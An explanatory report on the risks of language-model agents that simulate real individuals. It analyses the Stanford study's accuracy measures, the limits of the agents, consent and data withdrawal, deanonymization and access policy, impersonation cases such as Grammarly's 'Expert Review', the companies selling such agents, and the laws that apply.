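# Risks of Simulating Real People with Generative Agents

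## Checking how closely an agent matches its person

A generative agent of a real person is a language model that receives information about that person and tries to answer questions as they would. Researchers hope to use such agents to try out surveys and policies before asking real people, but an agent can misrepresent its person, expose private details or help someone impersonate them.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team led from Stanford University built agents of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, following a script about their life and views and adding follow-up questions of its own. To question an agent, the team's software puts the interview transcript into the prompt, the text a model works from, and asks the model (OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024) to answer as that person.

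Participants also answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. They took a test of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion, played economic games and took part in five social science experiments, then repeated these tests about two weeks later. Interview agents work from the transcript alone, survey agents from the person's survey answers, and interview-plus-survey agents from both.

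The most often repeated figure about these agents is 85%. In the 2024 paper, Park and colleagues reported that interview agents reproduced participants' GSS answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The agents got 68.85% of the answers right, so quoting the 85% without the comparison to participants makes them seem more accurate than they were.

The 85% is a ratio, which the team calls normalized accuracy. It divides the agent's accuracy by the participant's test-retest agreement, the share of questions to which the person gives the same answer both times:

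68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85

Dividing the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency makes sense because people waver, misread questions and click the wrong box, and an agent shouldn't lose marks for failing to predict a slip. But the ratio is hard to interpret, partly because it can exceed 1.0. Suppose someone answers yes to a question nine times out of ten. Two sittings will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while an agent that always answers yes will match a given sitting 90% of the time, for a normalized score of about 1.1.

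The more serious problem is at the bottom of the scale, where an agent with no information about any individual still scores well above zero. The revised version of November 2026, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, shows this clearly. Park and colleagues use a newer model, report raw accuracy in the main text and put the normalized figures in the supplement. The first column of numbers below is theirs, and the other two are calculated from it.

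| Source of the GSS answers | Accuracy | Divided by retest | Share of the distance from baseline to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, given to everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic agent | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview agent | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview-plus-survey agent | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the sample's most common answer requires no AI and scores 75% once its accuracy is divided by the retest accuracy. A demographic agent, which is given the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party, adds about one point of accuracy, while the interview adds ten. The interview's gain is real, and it covers half the distance between knowing nothing about a person and matching their answers as well as they do themselves on the retest. The 87% score describes the same result, but the halfway figure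 better shows how much the interview helped.

On the 150 GSS questions that count towards the 2026 score, a baseline that always gives the most common answer gets about 61 wrong, and the best prompted agent gets about 41 wrong. The person would change about 31 of their own answers if asked again. The agent returns one response per question and doesn't indicate which responses are wrong.

An agent can take some correct answers almost directly from the interview. Park and colleagues estimate that the interview contains the answer to about one in ten scored questions and evidence for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. For the remaining half, the model has to rely mostly on its general picture of people who resemble the participant.

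### Where the match breaks down

The agents do best on the GSS. On the Big Five personality inventory, demographic agents' trait scores correlate at 0.73 with participants' own, but their average error is 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as assigning every participant the sample average. The correlation can be high despite this error because it is calculated across the five traits within each person. An agent can therefore score well by matching the general shape of a profile, such as which traits most people rate highly, without information specific to its participant. Interview agents do better on both measures, with a correlation of 0.83 and an error of 0.57, and adding survey answers reduces the error to 0.47. When participants retake the test, their scores differ from their earlier ones by an average of 0.30.

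The agents failed to predict individual participants' choices in the economic games, which involved real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the sample mean for every player produces an average error of 0.28. Interview agents also score 0.28, interview-plus-survey agents 0.29, and demographic agents 0.27, with no significant difference among the types of agent. Interviewing participants about their lives for two hours therefore did not improve these predictions. An open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that the team fine-tuned, or trained further, on participants' responses reached 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean that an agent matches its person more closely.

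The five social science experiments test whether the agents as a group react to a treatment as the participants did. Effect sizes from the interview-plus-survey agents correlate with the human ones at 0.92, but they are too large by a median factor of 4.9. Both can be true because correlation ignores scale. The inflation matters for planning studies because the number of participants needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. A researcher who plans a study around an effect inflated 4.9 times will recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people it needs.

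Five points are also very few for a correlation. The 2024 version had 0.98, but one experiment in that calculation had a human effect size of 9.45 while the other four lay at 0.90 or below. Leave it out and the correlation among the remaining four is about 0.75. (In the 2026 figures all five human effects lie between 0.04 and 0.90.)

Park and colleagues also measured eight statistical distortions that earlier critics had found in simulated survey data. Interview-plus-survey agents shrink seven of them by roughly half compared with demographic agents, but none disappears.

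One of the seven is lost variety. Demographic agents' answers have 70% of the spread of real participants' answers, and interview-plus-survey agents' answers have 87%. Agents of people with unusual opinions give answers closer to the typical one, so those opinions are underrepresented.

Another mismatch is that agents' opinions follow their ideology more closely than real people's do. A self-described conservative may want more government spending on health, and a liberal may favour tougher courts. The average correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology is 0.26 among participants, 0.57 among demographic agents, and still 0.38 among the fuller agents. A political campaign that tested messages on these agents would encounter far fewer cross-pressured voters than exist in reality.

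Hyper-rationality is the distortion that did not shrink when the agents had richer personal information, and it probably explains their failure on the games. In the public goods game, each dollar a player puts into the common pot returns only fifty cents to that player, so someone who cared only about earnings would contribute nothing. Many people contribute anyway, but the agents' choices lean towards the money-maximizing option.

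### What changed between the versions

Two conclusions of the 2024 paper have not survived the revision intact.

The first version, in 2024, presented interviews as a better source than surveys. In a test on 100 participants, agents given survey and game responses instead of interviews reached a normalized accuracy of 0.76 on the GSS, against 0.85 for interview agents. In the 2026 version, the two sources are nearly equal, at 69.3% for survey agents and 69.4% for interview agents. Much of this difference between versions may come from a change in which answers were withheld from the agents. In 2024 the team withheld every answer in the same category as the question being predicted. In 2026 it withheld only the answers to the questions being asked, so an agent predicting someone's view of sex before marriage can see that person's view of sex between young teenagers. The 2026 rule suits users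 whose new questions will be close to those already asked, while the 2024 rule suits users who will ask about less related topics.

The timing of the survey also seems to matter. The survey answers in the agents' prompts came from the same round as the answers the agents had to predict. When Park and colleagues scored the agents against the second round instead, survey agents fell 0.85 points behind interview agents, and interview-plus-survey agents dropped from 72.8% to 70.7%. Survey answers apparently reflect, in part, the person's frame of mind that day.

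Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also replaced GPT-4o, and the team removed 27 GSS questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview script, many of them about plain facts such as education and employment. The interview agents' scores of 68.85% and 69.4% therefore come from different tests, so their closeness is weak evidence of whether newer models simulate people better.

The team's other conclusion in 2024 was that interviews narrowed the gaps in accuracy between political and racial groups. The 2026 results support this only for some agents and some groups. On the GSS, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups is 7.9 points for demographic agents. It is 5.2 for interview-plus-survey agents, which matches the gap in how consistently the participants themselves answer. With the interview alone it is 6.9, which is not a significant improvement. The racial gap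 is 1.8 points wider for interview agents than for demographic agents. No racial group lost accuracy, since the interview raised the average by nine points and the racial gap never exceeds 3.6. But the gain was uneven, and anyone who chose interviews to treat racial groups more equally would be relying on a result the team no longer finds.

### Tests by other researchers

The most thorough outside test comes from Columbia University. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) simulated specific individuals, as the Stanford team did, but from questionnaires instead of interviews. Each "digital twin" had one person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. The researchers then invited the same people back for 19 new pre-registered studies, asked the twins the same questions,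 and compared the two sets of answers on 164 outcomes. In all, 1,784 people took part.

Their measure of accuracy gives partial credit, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale where the person said 5 scores 0.83. Random answers score 0.629 on this measure, so its scores aren't directly comparable to the GSS percentages. The twins scored 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance, and a model given no personal information scored 0.734.

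For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins put people in the right order. The full twins did better than the demographic version, though both correlations were low, averaging 0.20 and 0.145. This test is harder than the Stanford correlation, because knowing how people in general answer doesn't raise the score. How people will rank is also hard to predict by any method. A conventional statistical model stayed below 0.29, even with the same background data and up to 650 other participants' real answers to the same question.

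Some of the twins' errors were systematic. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their humans were, and they had perfect scores on factual questions that people often got wrong. They were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. (The Stanford sample underrepresents the least educated, with 2.3% of participants lacking a high school degree against a target of 10.6%.) The twins also strongly showed the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic published experiment but not in a new one, probably because the classic experiment was in the model's training data. If so, success on famous studies is weak evidence of success on the next study.

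Park and colleagues respond directly to this work in the 2026 version. They agree that demographic agents represent people poorly. These agents matched the actual person on only 61% of answers, but matched a generic agent, which had no information about the person, on 75%. Agents prompted with interview and survey answers matched the person on 73% and the generic agent on 64%. In a test for stereotyping, these fuller agents agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction, by 3.6 points.

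This reply works for the GSS, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the Columbia twins also had rich self-reports and their answers were still closer to the generic model's than to their humans'. The newer model may account for some of the difference, although Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found modest results throughout. The questions probably account for more. You can infer a GSS answer from an interview about someone's life and views, or from the rest of their GSS answers, but you can't infer from these whether they will share a particular news article. The Stanford agents were also weaker on the games and experiments, which fits that explanation, and the Stanford team warns that an interview about fashion would be a poor way to predict exercise habits.

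The reply also comes from people with money at stake, as they disclose. Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst, who joined the author list for the revision, co-founded Prior Foundry, which simulates populations. The design, data collection and first analyses predate both companies, but the revisions do not. These financial interests don't make the numbers wrong, and several of the revised results are less flattering than the originals, but they are a reason to want replication by people without a stake. The Columbia researchers, for their part, were testing twins from a dataset that members of their own team had built.

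Opinion pollsters want a simulation to produce accurate totals for a population, whether or not each simulated person closely matches a real one. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a September report from the polling organisation Pew, compared synthetic surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

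This is the same tidiness that the Stanford measurements showed, but at the level of the population. If each simulated Republican gives the typical Republican answer, the parties move apart and dissent within each party disappears. These mistakes about individuals tend to run in the same direction, so they add up in the total instead of canceling out. Park and colleagues acknowledge that agents can predict each person's answers well and still understate how much the population varies.

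### Before relying on an agent

Whoever builds or buys an agent should first compare its score with those of the most common answer, the sample mean and a demographic agent, which all take almost no computation. If the agent can't beat them, there was no benefit in collecting a private interview to build it. On the economic games, the sample mean and the demographic agents did as well as agents built from two-hour interviews. In the Columbia studies, 14 demographic facts gave almost the same accuracy as more than 500 answers.

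The next check is to test the simulation on its intended use, with real answers from at least some of the people concerned. The right test depends on the purpose. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling simulated answers at random among the participants leaves the average and spread unchanged but removes all information about who thinks what. A simulation could therefore pass a test on averages and still be useless for identifying which patients will refuse a treatment. In their reconstruction of 12 behavioural studies, digital twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which individuals departed from them, and neither newer models nor richer personal data reliably reduced the number of humans a study needed.

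Expert judgement is a poor substitute for such a test. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to forecast the results of five experiments for humans and for twins. The experts' margin of error included the real human effect in all five experiments but missed the twins' effect in three. People who understand people reasonably well can still misjudge where a simulation will go wrong, so a confident but wrong result can end up in a policy memo. Test results also stop being reliable when the model changes. Demographic agents lost little of the variety in people's answers with GPT-4o, but much more with the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

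As a last precaution, researchers who store or share an agent's individual answers should label them as a model's predictions, and anyone who needs to know what a participant thinks has to ask the participant. Even on the GSS, the best prompted agent is wrong about its participant more than one time in four, and it does worst on people who differ from what their background suggests. If an agent answers that a churchgoing participant opposes abortion, that may be based on the interview or on what churchgoers usually think, and the answer looks the same either way.

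## Getting consent and protecting the interviews

The Stanford team worked for more than six months with the university's ethics board, the committee that approves research on people, to decide how to ask for consent. Under the main terms, which Park and colleagues give in their supplement, the team would use each person's data to build AI models that "aim to simulate how [they] might behave in specific situations" or answer certain survey questions. Other researchers might also get the agents and the data, strictly for academic purposes. Software would replace participants' names with pseudonyms, though personal details could still leak as researchers worked with the data.

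The team also told participants what it couldn't promise. Complete anonymity "remains challenging", and later models might infer more from the same data. Participants can withdraw at any time, even after finishing the study, and for 25 years the team will honour requests to remove data "to the best of our ability". It also promised to tell participants about major changes in the models that may affect their privacy. Some of these commitments will be hard to keep.

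### Agreeing to questions nobody has asked yet

Someone who signed up in June 2024 couldn't know which questions researchers would later ask the agent, or which model would generate its answers. Research ethicists use the term "broad consent" for agreeing to a range of future studies, within limits on who may run them and why. Biobanks depend on broad consent because they store tissue for experiments that nobody has designed yet.

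There is a good case for asking participants to consent once to future studies. Asking 1,052 people to approve every new question would stop most work with the agents, and many participants would probably rather decide once than answer requests for decades. A person who knows the purpose of the research, how to withdraw and who holds the data has made a real choice, even without seeing the questions, and it would be a little paternalistic to tell them otherwise.

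Unlike a tissue sample, an agent produces new statements about a particular person, including on subjects that the person would have refused to discuss. The team instructed its AI interviewer not to press anyone who explicitly refused to answer a question for privacy reasons. The agent has no such limit unless someone builds one in, so if a participant declined to talk about an arrest, their agent could still guess whether there was one.

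Broad consent therefore seems adequate for group results, which reveal little about any one person, but much less so for individual answers on private matters. A consent form could let people rule out topics in advance, and researchers could ask for consent again before a new kind of use. The promise to tell participants about new capabilities is a start, and the move from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 for the 2026 version seems like the sort of change they should be told about.

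That move also affects where the interviews go. The team's software puts the transcript into the prompt whenever it questions an interview agent, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model made by Anthropic. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) argue in *Necessary for What?* that giving a person's survey record to a model is a new use of personal data, and also a disclosure if a third party runs the model. A contract can limit what the operator keeps, but a participant could easily take a promise of academic use to mean that the interview stays inside universities.

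### Relatives and friends

The interview asks participants about their life story, including family and relationships, and about arrests "of loved ones, family members, friends, or themselves". The GSS also asks about parents and spouses. In the 2024 tests, agents matched participants' answers about a spouse's work status 74% of the time, so they were already predicting facts about people who had never taken part.

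Requiring consent from the people participants talk about would give every parent and former husband a veto over someone else's life story, including relatives whose cruelty is part of that story. Memoirists and oral historians don't work under such a rule, and it's hard to see why interview researchers should. But relatives carry some of the risk without any payment, warning or right to withdraw. The pseudonyms the team describes are for participants' own names, and anyone who identifies a participant can usually identify the participant's mother. An agent adds to the problem because it can answer questions about her that nobody asked the participant.

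Researchers can protect relatives and other people mentioned in an interview by removing their names and the most sensitive passages about them before building an agent, and by blocking questions about them. Seeking consent from relatives is probably the wrong remedy, but a relative who learns of the interview should be able to ask for a passage to be removed.

### What withdrawal would take

An agent that works from a prompt is fairly easy to retire. Deleting the transcript and survey answers removes the agent, because the underlying model never learned from them. The team then has to find any backups, copies on other researchers' computers, and answers the agent has already given.

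Fine-tuning makes withdrawal harder. For the 2026 version, Park and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' interviews and survey answers. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights so that it predicts the answers better. Each participant has a small influence on many of those weights, and nobody can isolate one person's influence and delete it. The team used five-fold cross-validation, dividing participants into five groups and predicting each group's answers with a model trained on the other four, so each participant's data shaped four of the five models.

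The sure way to remove that person is to discard those four and train them again. This is feasible here because the team trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole model, using data from about 840 people at a time. Retraining would not remove any copies if someone had published the weights, but Park and colleagues report that they have not publicly released the simulations built from the interviews.

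Researchers can reasonably leave published results, such as a table of averages, unchanged when a participant withdraws, because nobody could check results that changed with every withdrawal. But a fine-tuned model can keep answering new questions, so using it after a participant withdraws means continuing to use that person's data against their wishes.

The 25-year limit is odd too, because it restricts how long people can ask for removal but sets no date for destroying the interviews. It runs to about 2049, when the youngest participants will be 43. The oldest participant was 84, and the policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2025) raises the ethics of simulating people who have died but doesn't settle it. A fixed date for deleting the interviews or asking for consent again would help with both problems.

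Some people who gave interviews have no agent. Between 400 and 500 participants (counts differ) finished the first round but are not in the final sample of 1,052. The team compared them with that sample in 2026, so it still holds at least some of their data, and they need the same protection as everyone else.

### Why removing names is not enough

Ordinary facts can single a person out when combined, because each added fact narrows the group of people who fit. In a Pew survey that Wang, Shan and Ku examined, four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of respondents, eight survey answers singled out 18%, and the two sets together singled out 90%.

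To name the person behind a unique record in a dataset, someone needs outside knowledge that matches the record. That knowledge may come from a colleague, a former partner or a public profile. Interviews are especially exposed because people describe events in their lives that also appear in other sources.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested this risk on a different set of AI-led interviews. Anthropic had published 1,250 conversations with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists, after redacting some details. Twenty-four of the scientists' transcripts mentioned publications. Li linked six of the 24 to specific works using widely available models with web search, for under $0.50 an attempt. Some of the works were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee.

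That is a quarter of the transcripts that mentioned publications and about 5% of the scientists' interviews. Neither rate applies directly to the Stanford collection. Most people don't publish detailed accounts of their work, as scientists do. But the average Stanford participant spoke about 6,500 words, much of it life history, and obituaries and local news describe ordinary lives too. Li expects the risk to grow as unfinished papers appear and models get access to more sources, so a transcript that seems safe to publish now may not stay safe.

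The possible harms go beyond embarrassment, because some of the scientists doubted their own skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break an institution's rules. Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to inform participants and seek their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

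Anthropic's reply reasonably answers the charge that it lacked permission, but is weaker on whether participants understood the risk. Li notes that the AI interviewer assured people in the general workforce group that their words "won't be personally attributed to you". The advice to leave out identifying details also assumes that people can tell which details identify them. In several of the matched interviews, those details emerged gradually as participants answered follow-up questions. Stanford's AI interviewer asked an average of about 82 follow-up questions per interview, so its participants faced the same difficulty, but they had a clearer warning and the team kept their transcripts private.

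A transcript can also reveal things that the participant never said. The Stanford interviews state or hint at the answers to about half the scored GSS questions, so anyone who obtained a transcript could make informed guesses at those answers. An agent that accepts any question leaks some of the same information, even to users who never see the interview.

One remedy is to use less of the material. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, the agents' accuracy on the GSS fell by only 2.3 points, and they remained much more accurate than demographic agents. A much shorter interview might give most of the benefit, although a random fifth of a long conversation isn't quite the same as a short one. Wang, Shan and Ku found that demographic facts add little to predictions about individuals when the model already has some of their earlier answers. Leaving those facts out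 of the prompt would reduce accuracy only slightly and make the record much less distinctive.

### Who may question the agents

In 2024 Park and colleagues planned to keep the full interviews closed and let researchers query the agents through a Stanford server. They described three choices about access. First, Stanford could accept any question or only fixed ones, such as those in the study's own surveys. Open questions allow more research, but a user might question an agent until its answers identify the participant. Second, the server could return individual answers or only aggregates, which are safer but useless for simulations in which agents interact. Third, Stanford could admit every academic who signs an agreement, or require approval from the researcher's own ethics board. The stricter rule would especially slow machine-learning researchers, who don't usually need such approval.

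The plan combined these choices into two tiers. Suppose a political scientist wants to know what rural Americans think of gun laws. In the open tier, she signs a usage agreement, selects the agents of rural participants and chooses the GSS question about gun permits. The server returns the agents' combined result. If she wants to ask about a new bill, she can suggest a question and wait for Stanford to review it.

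In the restricted tier, she submits a statement explaining her research purpose and how the research might harm participants. If Stanford approves the project, she can ask about the bill in her own words and receive each agent's answer separately. She doesn't get the full interviews in either tier.

Even the open tier could reveal individual answers. Only about 30 participants were 75 or older, and a query that also specifies race and region might match just one of them, so the "aggregate" would be that person's answer. Someone could also work out a person's answer by comparing the totals for two groups that differ only by that person. The usual defences are a minimum group size and limits on overlapping queries, but neither appears in the published plan.

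The plan also included an audit log, a record of how researchers use the server, but sources differ on whether it was set up. *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, a January 2025 news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that the team had "established an audit log" for every agent, and that participants could see what their agents were doing and have complete control over them. In the May 2025 policy brief, however, Park and colleagues wrote only that they had "proposed the possibility of an audit log". The brief is probably more reliable because it is later and comes from the researchers, so participants may not be able to see what their agents are doing. A log that only Stanford can read might still reveal a researcher's carelessness, but it wouldn't help a participant decide whether to withdraw.

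The brief describes the two tiers as already operating, but the data statement in the November 2026 version describes a different arrangement. That arrangement is shown below alongside a dataset that Columbia University researchers released in 2025.

| Material | Stanford, November 2026 | Columbia's Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation code | Public | Public |
| Individual survey answers | Academic researchers, through an access process | Public |
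| Interview transcripts | Not publicly released | None collected |
| New questions to a simulated person | No procedure described | Anyone can build a twin and ask |

The 2026 statement allows more access than the open tier in one respect, because academic researchers can obtain individual participants' de-identified answers and demographic details, along with each agent's answers and accuracy scores. The political scientist could now compare real and simulated answers about gun permits person by person. The statement describes no way to answer her question about the new bill, so she would have to ask Stanford whether the restricted tier still exists.

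In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) openly published the dataset behind the Columbia twins. It contains the individual answers of 2,058 Americans to over 500 questions, including scales for anxiety and depression. Their ethics board ruled the study exempt because it involved "benign behavioral interventions" and answers from adults, a much lighter process than Stanford's, which took six months.

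Some of that difference is justified. Answers to a personality scale rarely appear anywhere else, so an outsider would find them harder to match to a person than a life story. But each record also includes 14 demographic answers and hundreds of others, so nearly every record is probably unique. An acquaintance who recognised someone from a few of those answers would also learn that person's depression score.

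Keeping the interviews private makes it harder for other researchers to check and improve on Stanford's work. Toubia and colleagues built their dataset partly because the Stanford data were not public, and anyone can now check or improve on their twins. Outside researchers can rescore the answers that Stanford shares, but they can't rebuild the interview agents without the interviews. Stanford could reduce this problem by running outsiders' code on its own server and returning only the scores.

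The biggest drawback of open release for participants is that they can't fully withdraw their data. Stanford can still delete an interview it hasn't released. If someone in Twin-2K-500 wants to withdraw, the Columbia team can remove their data from future downloads, but it can't recall the copies that other people already have.

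## Preventing impersonation and unauthorised copies

Even if Stanford restricts access to its interviews, people can still be imitated using their published writing, old messages and records of behaviour. Companies have already sold imitations made from such material.

Someone could misuse an agent by attributing its words to the participant it simulates. For instance, a campaign group could ask an agent about abortion and publish the answer as the participant's own view. In their 2025 policy brief, Park and colleagues warned that someone might manipulate an agent's answers to attribute defamatory statements to the person it represents.

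Posing as the person goes further, because the audience doesn't know that an AI is involved. A fraudster could use an agent to chat with a participant's sister about their childhood before asking her for money. *On the Ethical Considerations of Generative Agents* (Diamond and Banerjee, 2024) anticipated agents that impersonate friends, relatives or officials. People already do this with cruder AI tools. In mid-2025 someone imitated the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers and two American politicians. No reported fraud seems to have involved interview-based agents yet.

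An agent could also help someone predict and influence its participant. A charity might try fifty appeals on a donor's agent and send the donor the one that raised the most. Companies already do something similar with groups. According to Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, the American pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 simulated people to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. The aim was good, and nothing in the account suggests that CVS matched messages to the individuals behind the simulations.

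Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring a message to its recipient makes it more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues found that the model was more persuasive than human debaters when it knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, but had no clear advantage without them. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested written political messages on 8,587 people and found no significant benefit from tailoring. Neither study used personal information as detailed as a two-hour interview, so targeted influence through a detailed agent remains an anticipated harm.

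Building an agent of someone without their permission usually comes before another misuse, but it can be wrong by itself. If a man builds an agent of his former wife from ten years of text messages, she has reason to object even if it never leaves his laptop.

No misuse of the Stanford agents has come to light. This is mildly reassuring, though outsiders would struggle to detect one.

### The writers in Grammarly's "Expert Review"

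The best-documented case of unauthorised imitation involves Grammarly, a writing tool with millions of users. In August 2025 it launched "Expert Review", which gave AI-generated feedback under the names of real people. Subscribers paid $12 a month, according to Schneider's *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*. The people named included Stephen King, the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996, working journalists and some fairly obscure academics.

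None of them had agreed to take part. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) recounts that Julia Angwin, an investigative reporter, learned from another journalist's reporting that the tool used her name. One piece of advice under her name was to add an anecdote about a fictional person. Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* quotes her calling this "a deception that could end my career as a journalist".

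Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026 on behalf of hundreds of people, and the company withdrew the feature. Its chief executive said the feature had drawn on public information through other companies' models, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026).

Users knew the feedback came from AI, so this case involved unauthorised copying and false attribution but not the deception of a scam. It also shows that an inaccurate imitation can do harm. The advice under Angwin's name could damage her because it was so unlike her. Neither better simulation nor better security for interviews would have solved the problem, because the damage came from attaching her name to the output.

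### How much material a copy needs

Influencing or predicting someone requires some accuracy, but the 2026 tests with shortened interviews suggest that a copier may need less information than people assume. With a random fifth of each transcript (about 1,300 words, or 24 minutes of interview), the agents that Park and colleagues built still reached 67.1% on the GSS, compared with 69.4% with the full transcript. They kept about three quarters of their advantage over demographic agents.

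The participants' way of talking hardly affected the agents' accuracy, which was still 68.7% when the team replaced each transcript with bullet-pointed facts. Someone making an unauthorised copy would therefore need to know a good deal about the person's life and views, but wouldn't need recordings or even their exact words.

These results don't show that public posts would be enough. The remaining fifth of each transcript still consisted of answers to an interview designed to cover a whole life, and random deletion left pieces from all over it. A short self-description did much worse. Each participant had also written a paragraph about their background and personality, rather like a long social media profile, and agents that used it scored 59.7%, barely above the most-common-answer baseline. (The paragraphs were much shorter than the cut-down interviews, so length may explain part of the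 difference.)

Research also suggests that social media posts are a weak source for simulating most people. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024), Peters and Matz had GPT models estimate personality from Facebook status updates. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with users' own test scores. A more direct test would be to build agents of the same people from posts and from interviews, then give both the same survey, but nobody seems to have published one.

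Private records are probably a greater danger. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model predicted people's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use, collected with their consent. Many employers could assemble a similar record without asking. The code for Stanford's AI interviewer is also public, so someone could run the interview under a pretext such as a paid survey or a job application, and many job interviews last longer than 24 minutes.

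### The companies building agents

Three of the Stanford researchers co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of this kind. Dina reports that the company raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation in July 2026, less than six months after raising $100 million, and that it eventually wants to model all eight billion people on earth.

Simile doesn't use the Stanford interviews. Park and colleagues state that neither the interviews nor the agents have been or will be used commercially. But the company has still benefited from the study. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park explains that the 85% result persuaded the founders that they could offer simulations to clients, and that the buyer at CVS approached them after reading the paper. This breaks no promise, and universities often produce companies this way. But participants who received $60 for the interview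 and first round of tests might have liked to know that the study could lead to a $2 billion business.

To build its own agents, Simile recruits people through survey companies, including Gallup, and collects interviews and survey answers. Park describes the aim as learning the most about a person in the least time, and gives 15 minutes as an example. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel have given in-depth interviews for agents since autumn 2025. They promise that Gallup will never present simulated answers as human ones, but don't explain what the members agreed to.

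Those terms matter more for a company than for a university, because a company's clients may want to ask about almost anything. A panel member should know whether an employer or insurer can question their agent, whether Simile may train its own model on their answers, and what happens to the agent if someone buys the company. "Academic use only" settles most of these questions for the Stanford participants, but a commercial panel has no equally simple rule.

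Some agents may not need an interview. Park told Sequoia that Simile and its clients were discussing how to use data that clients already hold, in what he called a responsible and ethical way, citing CVS's 90 million customers as an example. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* advertises twins based on the observed behaviour of individuals, covering more than 100 million US adults, or more than 150 million in another version. The company calls its twins anonymized, but building agents from existing data doesn't require asking the people concerned, so a careful consent form for interviews wouldn't protect them.

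Companies could reduce the risk fairly easily because most of them sell information about groups. Simile's main measure of accuracy is the total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. Park considers anything below 0.15 strong evidence for a decision. A company that needs only group totals can separate agents from names and refuse to return any single agent's answers. These restrictions would be harder to apply when clients want to talk to the agents. On Simile's website, for example, the finance app Wealthfront praises "speaking with their simulated customers".

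YouGov, which also sells digital twins of its panel members, asks real members to verify simulated results. This mainly helps accuracy, but it could also let people see and challenge their twins' answers.

### What the law covers

Most laws on digital replicas deal with faces and voices, so they don't cover an agent that answers questions in plain text without a name or picture.

| Law or proposal | What it protects | Does it cover an agent that copies only opinions? |
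|---|---|---|
| US NO FAKES bill, as introduced in 2025 | Voice and visual likeness | No |
| Denmark's likeness law, as proposed in 2025 | Appearance, voice and other physical traits | No |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Name, picture and voice in advertising or trade | Only if someone sells it under the person's name |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), European Union | Information about an identifiable living person | Yes, with exceptions |
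| California Consumer Privacy Act | Personal information held by larger businesses, including inferred attitudes | Partly |

Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) describes how a federal appeals court allowed a reality television contestant's claim to proceed against Reface, an app that swaps users' faces with those of celebrities. In 2025, a New York court let voice actors pursue state-law claims over AI clones of their voices.

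Angwin has a reasonable argument under New York law because her claims concern her name. Her argument would be much weaker if Grammarly had attributed the same advice to "an investigative journalist". The NO FAKES bill as introduced does not cover even the use of authors' names. The Authors Guild supports the bill but has urged Congress to add that protection.

A few plaintiffs might get further in California, where judges have also recognised a broader right in a person's identity. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the game-show host Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig but did not use her name or face. A famous columnist's recognisable opinions might also count as identity, but strangers would recognise few of the Stanford participants from their opinions.

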